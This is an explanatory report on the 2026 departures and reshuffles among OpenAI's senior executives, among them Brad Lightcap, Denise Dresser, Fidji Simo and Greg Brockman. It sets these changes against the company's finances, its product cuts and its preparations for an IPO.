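# The departures of Brad Lightcap, Denise Dresser and Chris Malone from OpenAI in August 2026

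## OpenAI and the people who ran its business

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In August 2026, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, it lost three executives: Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer until that April; Denise Dresser, chief revenue officer; and Chris Malone, head of data centers. When Lightcap announced his exit, *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (Forlini, 2026) listed seven other leaders who had left or stepped down since April, including the heads of safety and of ethics. The departures could be ordinary turnover at a fast-growing company, a deliberate change of management, or a sign of trouble before the share sale. To judge between these explanations, readers need to know something about how the company earns and spends its money and who reported to whom.

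### What OpenAI sells

OpenAI sells access to its AI models in several forms. Individuals use ChatGPT for free or pay for a subscription. Companies buy ChatGPT for their staff, or pay to connect their own software to the models through an application programming interface (API). In March 2026, Codex, a tool that writes and edits software, had over 2 million weekly users, and ChatGPT had more than 900 million, including over 50 million subscribers, according to *OpenAI raises $122 billion to accelerate the next phase of AI* (OpenAI, 2026). The newest source of income is advertising, which OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in February 2026, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

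The enterprise business, meaning sales to companies and other organizations, brought in more than 40 percent of revenue in March 2026, and OpenAI expected it to match the consumer business by the end of the year. It was the part of the company that Lightcap and Dresser were most involved in, and where OpenAI competed hardest with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees.

### From nonprofit laboratory to public benefit corporation

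OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission was, and still is, to ensure that artificial general intelligence, a theoretical AI that could match or surpass people at most tasks, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to help pay for larger research. By the start of 2025 its leaders had decided that this structure was too unusual for the sums they wanted to raise. OpenAI wrote in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", meaning ordinary shares on ordinary terms.

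OpenAI adopted its present structure on 28 October 2025, after long talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and a business, OpenAI Group PBC. The Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to advance a stated mission and to consider people other than its shareholders. At the time of the change, the Foundation held 26 percent of the Group, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation controls the Group through special voting rights rather than its 26 percent stake. These rights let it appoint every member of the Group's board and replace directors at any time. The two boards overlap almost completely, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, sits on both.

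The practical value of this control is debatable. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, examined the corporate filings in its *November update* and found the result "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission, but a substantial improvement on the company's first proposal. Directors of the Group must put the mission above shareholders' interests when they decide on safety and security, and the Foundation can halt the release of a model. The campaign also noted that the Foundation's right to fire directors is not exclusive. The important change for investors was that the new corporation can pay them unlimited returns, which, as *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public* points out, cleared the way for a share sale.

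OpenAI's board removed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that it had lost confidence in him as a leader, and Greg Brockman, the president and a co-founder, quit within hours, as Giles (2023) reported in *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out*. Altman was chief executive again by the end of the month, with a new board, and Brockman also returned. Writing about the reshuffle of April 2026, gentic.news called the 2023 crisis the last major change at the top of the company.

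### Why OpenAI needed outside capital

In 2025 OpenAI took in $13 billion, above its target of $10 billion, and spent $34 billion, according to Financial Times reporting summarized in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). About $19 billion of the spending went on research and development and close to $6 billion on sales and marketing. AI companies spend much of their money on compute, which includes the chips, data centers and power they use to train and run their models.

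OpenAI's cash outflow in 2025 was well below the $21 billion difference between those two totals. *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026), also relaying the Financial Times, puts it at $8.5 billion. Some costs, such as pay in shares, add to a loss without using cash. Share-based pay also explains why two figures circulate for OpenAI's loss in the third quarter of 2026. The company told investors of an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, as 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) explains in a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. With that pay included, the loss is $13.5 billion.

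Blake cites internal projections that OpenAI would use up about $278 billion of cash from 2026 through 2030. A company using cash at that rate has to keep finding people willing to buy its shares or lend to it.

On 31 March 2026 OpenAI announced the largest private fundraising on record, $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. A valuation is the price of the whole company implied by what investors pay for a part of it. OpenAI's figure is "post-money", meaning it includes the new cash, so the investors priced the existing business at $730 billion and would own about 14 percent of the total. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) gives valuations of $157 billion for October 2024 and $300 billion for March 2025, so the valuation had risen more than fivefold in a year and a half.

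OpenAI described the $122 billion as "committed capital". Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). But $35 billion of Amazon's money, more than a quarter of the round, depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone, and neither had happened yet. Even the full $122 billion would cover less than half of the cash that OpenAI expected to use by 2030.

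### The IPO and the figures around it

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which it must publish regular accounts. The company usually sells only a small part of itself. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. If all that money came from newly issued shares, the buyers got a little over 5 percent of the company.

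Before an IPO in the United States, a company has to submit a registration statement, known as the S-1, to the Securities and Exchange Commission. If it files confidentially, the regulator reviews a draft before the public can see it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed such a filing on 8 June 2026, saying it expected the news to leak. A confidential filing starts the process without committing the company to a date. It also means that outsiders have to rely on the company's announcements and on documents that reach the press through investors, which is one reason figures for OpenAI's finances so often disagree.

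Annualized revenue is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year. In March 2026 OpenAI was taking in $2 billion a month, or $24 billion annualized, though its revenue for all of 2025 was $13 billion. The measure is useful for a fast-growing company because last year's total is soon out of date, but it assumes that the recent pace will hold.

Companies can also choose how to calculate annualized revenue. OpenAI combines the income from active subscriptions with a projection of what customers who pay by use will spend over a year, according to Landymore. In October 2026 the company told investors that its annualized revenue for September was almost $50 billion, less than it had signaled earlier, according to a Reuters source familiar with the matter (KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*). Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less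 than previously reported*, put the difference at about $20 billion. Blake attributes it to a change of method, not a collapse in sales. Actual revenue for the third quarter was $10 billion, equivalent to $40 billion a year, so even the lower annualized figure was above OpenAI's recent rate.

A tender offer is an organized purchase of shares from existing holders, which lets employees of a private company sell shares before an IPO. At a valuation of $852 billion, one thousandth of one percent of OpenAI would sell for about $8.5 million. OpenAI arranged one such sale in October 2025, worth $6.6 billion at a valuation of $500 billion, and another of $7 billion in 2026 at $852 billion, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI年化营收突破400亿美元！潜在IPO前夕再获强劲增长动能* (2026), which relays anonymous sources. OpenAI bought the shares itself in the 2026 sale, whereas in the past it had brought in outside investors to buy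 them. Two former employees told Forlini that many people, including some outside the leadership, had made around $10 million. Such payouts are relevant to the departures because a manager who has already sold some shares has less reason to stay until the IPO.

### Who held which post at the start of 2026

Altman divided the work at the top of OpenAI in May 2025, when he hired Fidji Simo as CEO of Applications. Simo was then head of the grocery delivery company Instacart and a member of OpenAI's board. In a memo published as *OpenAI Expands Leadership with Fidji Simo* (OpenAI, 2025), Altman told staff that OpenAI had become a product company and an infrastructure company as well as a research laboratory. He gave Simo the existing business and operational teams, while research, compute and safety continued to report directly to him.

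Simo started in August 2025. Altman seemed glad to hand over the work. When asked whether OpenAI might come to resemble Google's parent company, with its many separate businesses, he said that he could not run four companies and that "It's an open question if I can run one" (Heath, 2025, *The power shift inside OpenAI*). Simo's appointment looked like preparation for an IPO because she had helped take Instacart public and because Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, had the task of getting OpenAI ready for one. At the height of Simo's authority, two-thirds of the organization reported up to her (Hinchliffe, 2026, *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives*).

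| Person | Post at the start of 2026 | Reported to | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive (CEO) | The board | The whole company; research, compute and safety directly |
| Greg Brockman | President | Altman | Infrastructure, including Stargate; writing code |
| Fidji Simo | CEO of Applications | Altman | Products, business and operations |
| Brad Lightcap | Chief operating officer (COO) | Simo or Altman (accounts differ) | Daily business |
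| Sarah Friar | Chief financial officer (CFO) | Probably Simo | Finance and preparation for the IPO |
| Denise Dresser | Chief revenue officer (CRO) | Lightcap | Sales to companies and customer relations |
| Chris Malone | Head of data centers | Probably Brockman's side of the company | Construction of data centers |

Lightcap joined OpenAI in 2018 and was its finance chief before becoming chief operating officer in 2022. A chief operating officer runs a company's daily business so that the chief executive can focus on strategy, investors and, in Altman's case, research. Of the business managers, Lightcap had the longest record and the least clear place in the hierarchy. In August 2025 Heath expected Simo to oversee both Lightcap and Friar, but added that OpenAI had not settled the reporting lines. Forlini writes that Lightcap "still reported" to Altman after his role changed in April 2026,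 which suggests that he had done so all along. The formal and working reporting lines may have differed, since Heath also describes Lightcap as closely aligned with Altman.

A chief revenue officer is in charge of sales and customer relations. OpenAI had no such post until December 2025, when it hired Dresser from Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service. Fortune's *Slack CEO leaves Salesforce to become OpenAI’s first revenue chief* (2025) presented the hire as part of an effort to tackle multibillion-dollar losses. The job covered revenue strategy for the enterprise business and "customer success", which means helping clients use what they have bought so that they renew and buy more. OpenAI had more than one million business customers at the time, according to its notice of the appointment (OpenAI, 2025). Dresser reported to Lightcap, according to TechRadar's *Open AI poaches Slack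 CEO as its chief revenue officer*, although OpenAI's notice quoted Simo. Lightcap gave up his post in April 2026.

Malone, who had earlier worked at Meta and Google, joined OpenAI in March 2025 and ran its data center buildout, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms its data centre chief left as it pivots to leasing*. He arrived shortly after OpenAI announced Stargate, its program of very large data centers with Oracle and SoftBank. A head of data centers has to make sure the buildings that house the company's chips go up on time, with enough power and cooling, so Malone's work had little to do with customers.

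Brockman oversaw Stargate, and reporters in late 2025 differed on how he spent his time. Goldman (2025), in *Meet the power broker of the AI age*, portrayed him as the company's "builder-in-chief", who appeared on television with the head of the chipmaker AMD to promote a deal between the two companies. The Information's org chart of OpenAI (2025), updated the same month, shows him reporting to Altman and spending most of his time writing code. In both accounts, he did not run sales or the business teams under Simo, but by August 2026 he had taken over many of her responsibilities.

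## The reorganization and exits of April 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI's leaders decided to drop smaller projects and concentrate on coding tools and business customers. On Friday 3 April, during a company break, Fidji Simo sent staff a memo announcing changes to the management of OpenAI's business. Two weeks later, three more senior people left on the same day.

### The cut in side projects

By early 2026 OpenAI had many products besides ChatGPT and Codex, including the video generator Sora, the web browser Atlas, new hardware, and shopping features for ChatGPT. Anthropic had built a dominant position among companies and software developers, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*. Simo told staff in March that Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call" and that OpenAI could not miss its moment "because we are distracted by side quests".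 Altman and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, were choosing which areas to give up and expected to tell staff within weeks, Arámburo (2026) reported in *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business*.

Simo also wrote, in an internal note quoted by Thurrott, that OpenAI had spread itself across too many apps, which was slowing it down and making it harder to reach the quality it wanted. To fix this, OpenAI planned to combine ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas into a single "superapp".

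Shopping was one of the first areas OpenAI scaled back. The company had already retreated from selling goods directly inside ChatGPT when Simo's remarks became public, according to Peers in *OpenAI, Musk and Focus*. On 24 March it announced that ChatGPT would help people browse products but move away from handling purchases, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026).

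OpenAI announced the end of Sora on the same day. The app, which made videos from written descriptions, was released in September 2025 and reached the top of Apple's App Store. Its users peaked at around one million and then fell below 500,000, while it cost roughly $1 million a day to run, according to The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI*. That is about $365 million a year, or 1 percent of what OpenAI spent in 2025, so freeing up chips probably mattered more than saving money. All the leading AI companies were short of processing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). In a statement to Engadget for *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson also cited growing demand for compute and said the Sora researchers would keep working on simulations of the physical world for use in robotics.

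Closing Sora also lost OpenAI a $1 billion investment from Disney, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026). The website and app stopped on 26 April, and the API was scheduled to stop on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

OpenAI's purchase of TBPN, an online talk show about technology, was one exception to the new discipline. The company announced the deal on 2 April, the day before the memo.

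### The memo of 3 April

Field's *OpenAI’s AGI boss is taking a leave of absence* prints the full memo. Simo, whose title had recently changed from CEO of Applications to CEO of AGI Deployment, presented the news as three updates from her organization.

She wrote first that Lightcap had "decided to transition into a new role focused on special projects" and would report to Altman. She explained that he had been the company's "go-to for complex deals and investments" and could now put all his energy into them. The only project she named was DeployCo, which OpenAI launched in May as the OpenAI Deployment Company. In April it was still a possible joint venture with private equity firms, which could bring in many business customers at once because they buy and run other companies. Its reported valuation was $10 billion before new investment, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs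 step back for health reasons* (2026).

This explains why OpenAI wanted Lightcap on the venture, but not why he had to give up the post of chief operating officer or why nobody else received the title. Altman had enlarged the post only a year earlier, in March 2025, when he gave Lightcap charge of "business strategy, key partnerships, infrastructure, and operational excellence". Nusca (2025) wondered in Fortune's newsletter whether Lightcap might become the next chief executive, but Simo's arrival that summer made this less likely.

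Simo's appointment also seems to have put a manager between Lightcap and Altman. Сизов (2026), in *Фіджі Сімо залишає посаду №2 в OpenAI*, writes that Lightcap and the finance chief, Sarah Friar, began reporting to Simo when she took the job. The memo fits this account better than one in which Lightcap had reported to Altman all along, because Simo announced his move as a change within her organization and mentioned Altman as part of the new arrangement. If so, Lightcap gave up the daily running of the business and went back to reporting directly to the chief executive. He might have asked for this if he preferred making deals, or OpenAI might have offered it to move a long-serving executive aside. Simo's statement that he had "decided" to do it is weak evidence either way.

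Dresser took over "Brad's scope" and kept her post as chief revenue officer. Simo cited Dresser's decades of experience selling to companies. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, took over Lightcap's responsibility for the company's dealings with government and for OpenAI for Countries, its program of partnerships with national governments, but Simo gave no reason for this change.

The second update was that Kate Rouch, the chief marketing officer, was stepping down to recover from breast cancer. She was diagnosed shortly before she started the job, according to *Fidji Simo's medical leave from OpenAI* (Hinchliffe, 2026). "You can't outwork your body," Rouch wrote on LinkedIn. She hoped to return to a narrower role when her health allowed. Gary Briggs, a former marketing chief of Meta who had filled in for Rouch during an earlier leave, ran the department in the meantime and reported to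 Kwon.

Simo's last announcement was that she was taking medical leave "for the next several weeks" because of postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), a chronic condition in which the heart races when a person stands up. She had relapsed a few weeks before joining OpenAI and had since postponed tests and treatments to avoid missing a day of work. While she was away, Brockman would handle products, including the superapp, and Kwon, Friar and Dresser would look after the business side. Simo gave no reason for choosing Brockman beyond the need for cover, and wrote that there was already "a great strategy to execute on". She did not return to the post, and in July she moved to a part-time advisory role.

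The medical explanations are credible. Simo had spoken publicly about her illness long before OpenAI hired her, and in 2021 she founded an institute to improve care for people with neuroimmune disorders. Both women also gave more detail than a polite excuse would require.

The connection between the medical leave and Lightcap's move is less clear. Axios wrote that Simo's absence had set off the wider reshuffle, which is true of the temporary arrangements. But Simo wrote that Dresser would report directly to her, and added that she "couldn’t be more excited to partner even more closely" with Dresser, which makes sense only as a plan for after Simo's return. OpenAI had probably decided to move Lightcap out of the post for other reasons, and announced it on the day his superior went on leave.

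OpenAI did not address any of this in its public statement, telling reporters that it had "a strong leadership team" and could continue "with continuity and momentum". Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) instead called the news a major change to the company's senior leadership before a possible share sale that year.

### What landed on Dresser

When Dresser joined OpenAI, Lightcap and, above him, Simo stood between her and Altman. After the memo only Simo did, and she was on leave. Simo did not name anyone to run the business side as a whole, and wrote only that Kwon, Friar and Dresser would "hold down the fort". The three presumably answered to Altman, who had hired Simo so that he would not have to manage this part of the company. On 24 March Altman had also told staff that he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to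 concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and data centers, according to Palazzolo and Efrati in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*.

Dresser now had three jobs: she still ran sales to companies and customer relations, she did most of the work of a chief operating officer, and she shared Simo's business duties with two colleagues who had their own departments to run. One of them, Friar, was also preparing the company for its IPO. Hinchliffe judged the size of Simo's job by the number of executives needed to cover for her, which was four including Brockman.

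On 8 April, four months after OpenAI announced her appointment, Dresser (2026) wrote in *The next phase of enterprise AI* that she had "just wrapped" her first 90 days, which would mean that she started in early January. She had met hundreds of customers in that time. She also repeated the target of matching the consumer business by the end of 2026. To meet it, sales to companies would have had to rise by almost half in nine months, even if consumer revenue had stayed flat.

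Dresser's work soon went well beyond sales. On 13 April, ten days after the reorganization, Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) reported on an internal memo in which she discussed OpenAI's partnerships, an area that had been part of Lightcap's remit. Dresser, who had completed one full quarter as revenue chief, described demand from business customers through a new partnership with Amazon as "frankly staggering". She wrote that the older partnership with Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, had been "foundational to our success" but had also "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are". Many of those customers used Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models from different developers.

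### The exits of 17 April

Kevin Weil, Bill Peebles and Srinivas Narayanan all announced on Friday 17 April that they were leaving.

Weil had joined in June 2024 as chief product officer, after senior jobs at Instagram and Twitter. In September 2025 he announced OpenAI for Science, a group that applied the company's models to research. Its main product was Prism, a workspace for scientists launched in January 2026. Weil said he was leaving because the group was being "decentralized into other research teams". WIRED's *OpenAI Executive Kevin Weil Is Leaving the Company* reports that OpenAI closed Prism, moved its team of about ten people to the group that makes Codex, and spread the rest of Weil's staff across product, research and infrastructure. A spokesperson called this part of an effort to unify the company's business and product strategy. The changes eliminated the separate science group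 and Weil's job, but OpenAI continued to work on science and released GPT-Rosalind, a series of models for the life sciences, at almost the same time.

Peebles, who had led Sora, left 24 days after OpenAI announced Sora's closure and nine days before the app stopped working. OpenAI may well have had work for him, since the research team was to continue with its simulations, but his farewell note suggests that he disliked the new direction. He thanked Altman for letting his team pursue ideas far from the company's main plans and wrote that "cultivating entropy is the only way for a research lab to thrive long-term", as Peters reported in *OpenAI’s former Sora boss is leaving*. By entropy he meant variety, as opposed to having everyone work on the most important thing. He also argued that research like Sora needs protection from a company's core product priorities, according to Quartz (2026),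 which was almost the reverse of what Simo had asked for a month earlier.

Narayanan, the chief technology officer for business applications, said that he was leaving to spend time with his family. He had spent three years at OpenAI and had built up an applied engineering team that began with roughly 40 people. The Next Web grouped his exit with Weil's and Peebles's under a headline about OpenAI killing its side quests, and called all three "inseparable" from the decisions before them. That account does not fit Narayanan's exit very well, because OpenAI was cutting other projects to support business software. WIRED described his and Peebles's exits as unrelated to Weil's. Narayanan's departure may have mattered more to the enterprise plan than the other two, since he worked on the technical side of the products that Dresser's teams sold.

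### Who had actually left

| Person | Change in April 2026 | Reason given | Kind of change | At OpenAI at the end of April? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brad Lightcap | From COO to special projects | To focus on complex deals | Reassignment | Yes |
| Denise Dresser | Added most of Lightcap's duties | Experience with business customers | Reassignment | Yes |
| Greg Brockman | Added products | Cover for Simo | Temporary reassignment | Yes |
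| Fidji Simo | Medical leave | POTS | Health | Yes, on leave |
| Kate Rouch | Gave up the marketing post | Recovery from cancer | Health | Yes, on leave |
| Kevin Weil | Left | His group was broken up | Closed project | No |
| Bill Peebles | Left | No direct reason; Sora was closing | Closed project | No |
| Srinivas Narayanan | Left | Time with family | Personal | No |

Press accounts soon grouped these cases together. After reporting the three exits, Quartz cited Lightcap, Simo and Rouch as further examples of "churn", and The Next Web placed the same three under the heading "The leadership vacuum". The April total is three departures, or six if it includes people who changed jobs or fell ill. In August, Fortune (2026) listed Weil, Peebles and Narayanan as executives who had "stepped down", along with Barret Zoph, the head of enterprise sales, who left in June, five months after returning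 to the company.

Anyone who adds up such lists may count the same person twice. Simo appears in April, when she went on leave, and again in July, when she gave up the post. Lightcap appears in April, when he stopped being chief operating officer, and again in August, when he left OpenAI. His April move is the hardest of the eight to explain from what OpenAI said at the time, since he was not ill, his part of the business was growing, and he was not covering for anyone.

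## Greg Brockman's takeover of products and operations, May to July 2026

Greg Brockman took charge of products in April 2026, when Fidji Simo went on a medical leave that she expected to last several weeks. Six weeks later OpenAI officially made him head of products. Simo gave up her post in July, leaving Brockman in charge of most of what Altman had hired her to run.

### The reorganization of 15 May

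OpenAI announced the change on Friday 15 May, and Brockman explained it to staff in a memo, according to The Verge's *OpenAI keeps shuffling its executives in bid to win AI agent battle* (2026). The company had decided to focus that year on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks such as booking a trip. Brockman wrote that OpenAI would "invest in a single agentic platform" and merge ChatGPT with Codex. The developer API joined them in one product organization, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*, which cited a copy of the memo seen by WIRED.

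The new organization had four parts. AIChief's *OpenAI Reshuffles Leaders to Conquer AI Agent Race*, a rewrite of The Verge's report, lists them with their heads:

| Part | Head | Previous post at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Core product and platform | Thibault Sottiaux | Engineering lead for Codex |
| Critical enterprise industries | Nick Turley | Head of ChatGPT |
| Consumer, including health, commerce and personal finance | Ashley Alexander | Vice president of healthcare products |
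| Core infrastructure, ads, data science and growth | Vijaye Raji | Chief technology officer of applications |

All four people Brockman appointed at this stage already worked at OpenAI. He put an engineer who had worked on the coding tool in charge of the platform that ChatGPT would share with other products, and moved Turley, the head of ChatGPT, to business products. Turley's new customers were about 2 million businesses, according to a Fortune (2026) article on the planned "superapp". They were far fewer than ChatGPT's users, but each paid much more.

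Raji's "core infrastructure" probably did not include the data centers. Chris Malone, who ran them, reported directly to Brockman before a later reorganization of the infrastructure team.

The stated aim was to "bring agents to ChatGPT scale" and make the products more useful to both individuals and organizations. Brockman also wrote that OpenAI wanted "to win across both consumer and enterprise", according to The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"*. This was broader than the March plan, in which Simo told staff to concentrate on coding and business customers. But the plans are compatible if one agent can serve everyone, because the same engineers can then work for both markets. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI wanted a simpler set of products before a possible IPO.

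Besides products, Brockman took over OpenAI's "scaling" arm, according to AIChief, which does not explain the term. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about a later Verge article on Brockman, describes the arm as "virtually every part of the commercial operation". If that is right, Denise Dresser, the revenue chief, came under Brockman in May, though Simo's April memo had said that Dresser would report to Simo. Brockman had authority over Dresser by August at the latest, when he phoned to tell her that her time at the company was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*.

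Accounts from May differ on whether the new arrangement was permanent. The Next Web wrote that Brockman had "permanently" taken charge of product strategy. The Decoder reported OpenAI's statement that Simo had worked on the restructuring herself and that the company expected her back. It is hard to see what job she would have returned to, since products had been the largest part of her work and now belonged to Brockman, a co-founder who reported to Altman. OpenAI may have planned a narrower role for her, or it may not have wanted to announce a sick executive's exit before she had decided whether to leave. If OpenAI described her part in the planning correctly, Brockman is unlikely to have taken over her work against her wishes.

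By early June, OpenAI had a more definite plan to redesign the ChatGPT website and mobile app around agents. Users would also be able to write code, make images and open outside services such as Canva and Booking.com there. Fortune took these details from a newspaper report based on unnamed current and former employees. Codex had passed 5 million weekly users, up from 2 million in March, which helps explain why Brockman gave the central job to someone from the Codex team.

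### Barret Zoph's second exit

Barret Zoph, the head of enterprise sales, left in June. He had first joined OpenAI in 2022 and left in the fall of 2024 to help found Thinking Machines Lab, a competitor led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. He returned in mid-January 2026 with colleagues Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz.

The two companies gave different accounts of that move. Fortune (2026), citing the technology publication Core Memory, reported that Murati told her staff she had fired Zoph for "unethical conduct". Simo wrote to OpenAI's staff that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati fired him two days later. Simo also said publicly that his hiring had been under way for several weeks. Neither Zoph nor either company commented to Fortune on the record.

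Zoph, who had been the technology chief at Thinking Machines, reported to Simo. Soon after he returned, OpenAI put him in charge of its push to win business customers. He left after five months. Field (2026) reports in *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months* that OpenAI confirmed his departure to The Verge and that he posted a farewell on the company's internal Slack. He did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and Field gives no reason for his exit.

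The company's new structure may help explain why Zoph left. The executive who had hired him had been away since April. Dresser was responsible for sales to companies, and Turley had led products for enterprise industries since May, so Zoph was one of three senior people working on the same customers. He may have found little left to run. But he had also left three jobs in less than two years, so ordinary turnover could explain his departure even without the reorganization.

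His departure still mattered to the business because he ran enterprise sales, which OpenAI had told investors and staff were a priority. He left in the same month that OpenAI disclosed its confidential IPO filing. Dresser, who had already taken on most of Brad Lightcap's duties as chief operating officer, then had one fewer senior colleague to share the work.

### Simo's resignation and what passed to Brockman

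Simo told staff on 9 July that she planned to step down because her chronic illness, POTS, had worsened. She would stay on as an adviser. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* cites The Wall Street Journal for the news and describes Simo as the company's second-ranking executive. She had been in the job for less than a year and on leave for the last three months.

Her illness is enough to explain her resignation. She had described the relapse in April, before OpenAI filed for its IPO, and she gave the same reason in July. The timing was still awkward for OpenAI, which had disclosed the filing a month earlier and was losing someone who had already helped take a company public.

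On the day Simo resigned, OpenAI carried out much of the product plan she had begun. It merged Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app, introduced an agent called ChatGPT Work and retired the Atlas browser. It also released GPT-5.6, a new model in three versions, which most early users liked. Less than eight weeks after Brockman's memo, the company had done what he said it would do. Platformer wrote that Simo's exit left OpenAI's focus and its org chart "in flux", but the releases suggest that this was too pessimistic about the focus.

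The new model also seems to have helped sales. According to Financial Times reporting that Parekh summarizes, OpenAI's annualized revenue rose 35 percent in the first part of the third quarter, to more than $40 billion, after a slow start to the year. The reorganization cannot explain much of the increase, since GPT-5.6 was also far cheaper than Anthropic's best model. OpenAI also later gave investors a lower figure for annualized revenue than it had signaled. But the summer's results make it harder to argue that managers were leaving because the business was collapsing.

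On 10 July, PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) reported that Brockman would oversee the ChatGPT product business. He had already been doing so for three months, but now nobody expected Simo to return and take it back.

By August, Brockman oversaw infrastructure construction and the consumer and enterprise product teams, including ChatGPT and Codex. Field, who covers OpenAI for The Verge, described him in its interview *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* as the company's day-to-day operational leader. Sottiaux told TechCrunch that he liked to say everyone reports to Greg in the end (relayed in Ukrainian in Сизов, 2026, *Керівники OpenAI звільняються з компанії*). He was exaggerating, but the product and infrastructure teams did report to Brockman.

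Palazzolo's *OpenAI*, The Information's org chart of the company, was updated on 16 July but still described Brockman as spending "most of his time writing code". That does not fit his takeover of products and operations. The same words appeared in the 2025 edition, so they were probably out of date. The chart put OpenAI's staff at roughly 4,500.

Brockman's position was stronger than Simo's had ever been in one respect, because he could decide what OpenAI built for its customers and also oversaw the data centers those products would run on. Altman remained chief executive and focused on the IPO, research and the company's long-term direction.

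Brockman may not have planned this. The Verge's *It's Greg Brockman's OpenAI now*, published on 20 August, describes him as having "quietly amassed power" while other executives left. In the interview, Field was more cautious about his intentions: "It's not like he had this master plan of amassing power". She thought he had gained the most power from Simo's absence and little from the exit of Kate Rouch, the marketing chief. The order of events supports her, since Simo's illness created the opening in April and OpenAI made the arrangement official before it announced, and perhaps before it knew, that Simo would not return.

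The case for a deliberate change of management is stronger for the period after July. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites an unnamed source familiar with the matter as saying that Brockman was building a leadership team to overtake Anthropic among business customers. Someone with that aim would want to choose his own sales chief. Until Simo resigned, the senior managers on the business side were her appointees or Altman's.

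Altman had his own reasons to agree. He had been handing over daily management since he hired Simo. Field thinks Altman prefers long-term questions and saw Brockman as someone he could trust with the rest.

### Brockman's earlier standing at OpenAI

Brockman dropped out of college in 2010 to join the payments company Stripe, where he became chief technology officer. He left in 2015 to co-found OpenAI and held the same title there, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Joshua Achiam, a longtime OpenAI researcher, testified in 2026 at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another co-founder. He described Brockman as the "engineering workhorse" who, in OpenAI's early years, pushed to build the large systems on which the company trained its AI. Achiam named Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, as the "main leaders"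 of that time, according to The Verge's trial update *Achiam talked about the roles of Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever*.

The same case revealed early disagreements between Brockman and Altman. In emails from the company's first years, Brockman and Sutskever asked why Altman cared so much about being chief executive and how this related to his political ambitions. They also worried that one person might end up controlling artificial general intelligence. Brockman's private journal, which Musk's lawyers obtained through the lawsuit, included entries about his own wish to be in charge and to become very rich. Field summarized these documents from memory in the interview. The documents are better evidence than anonymous recollections because the participants wrote them at the time, but they are about a decade old.

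Altman became chief executive in 2019, and Brockman lost most of his management duties. This report's only source for this is Сизов's Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, which does not say who made the decision or why. The article also cites *Empire of AI*, by the journalist Karen Hao, which describes Brockman as an undeniable contributor to projects such as OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, but also as a disruptive presence who stirred up internal competition. According to the book, that competition helped bring about the crisis of November 2023.

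The crisis brought Brockman closer to Altman. When the board removed Altman, it also took away Brockman's chairmanship, and Brockman resigned within hours. For a few days the two considered starting a company together or leading a new group at Microsoft. In Field's view, Brockman's resignation mattered a great deal because some of the people Altman had trusted most had voted against him. It was also a risk, since nobody knew then whether Altman would return.

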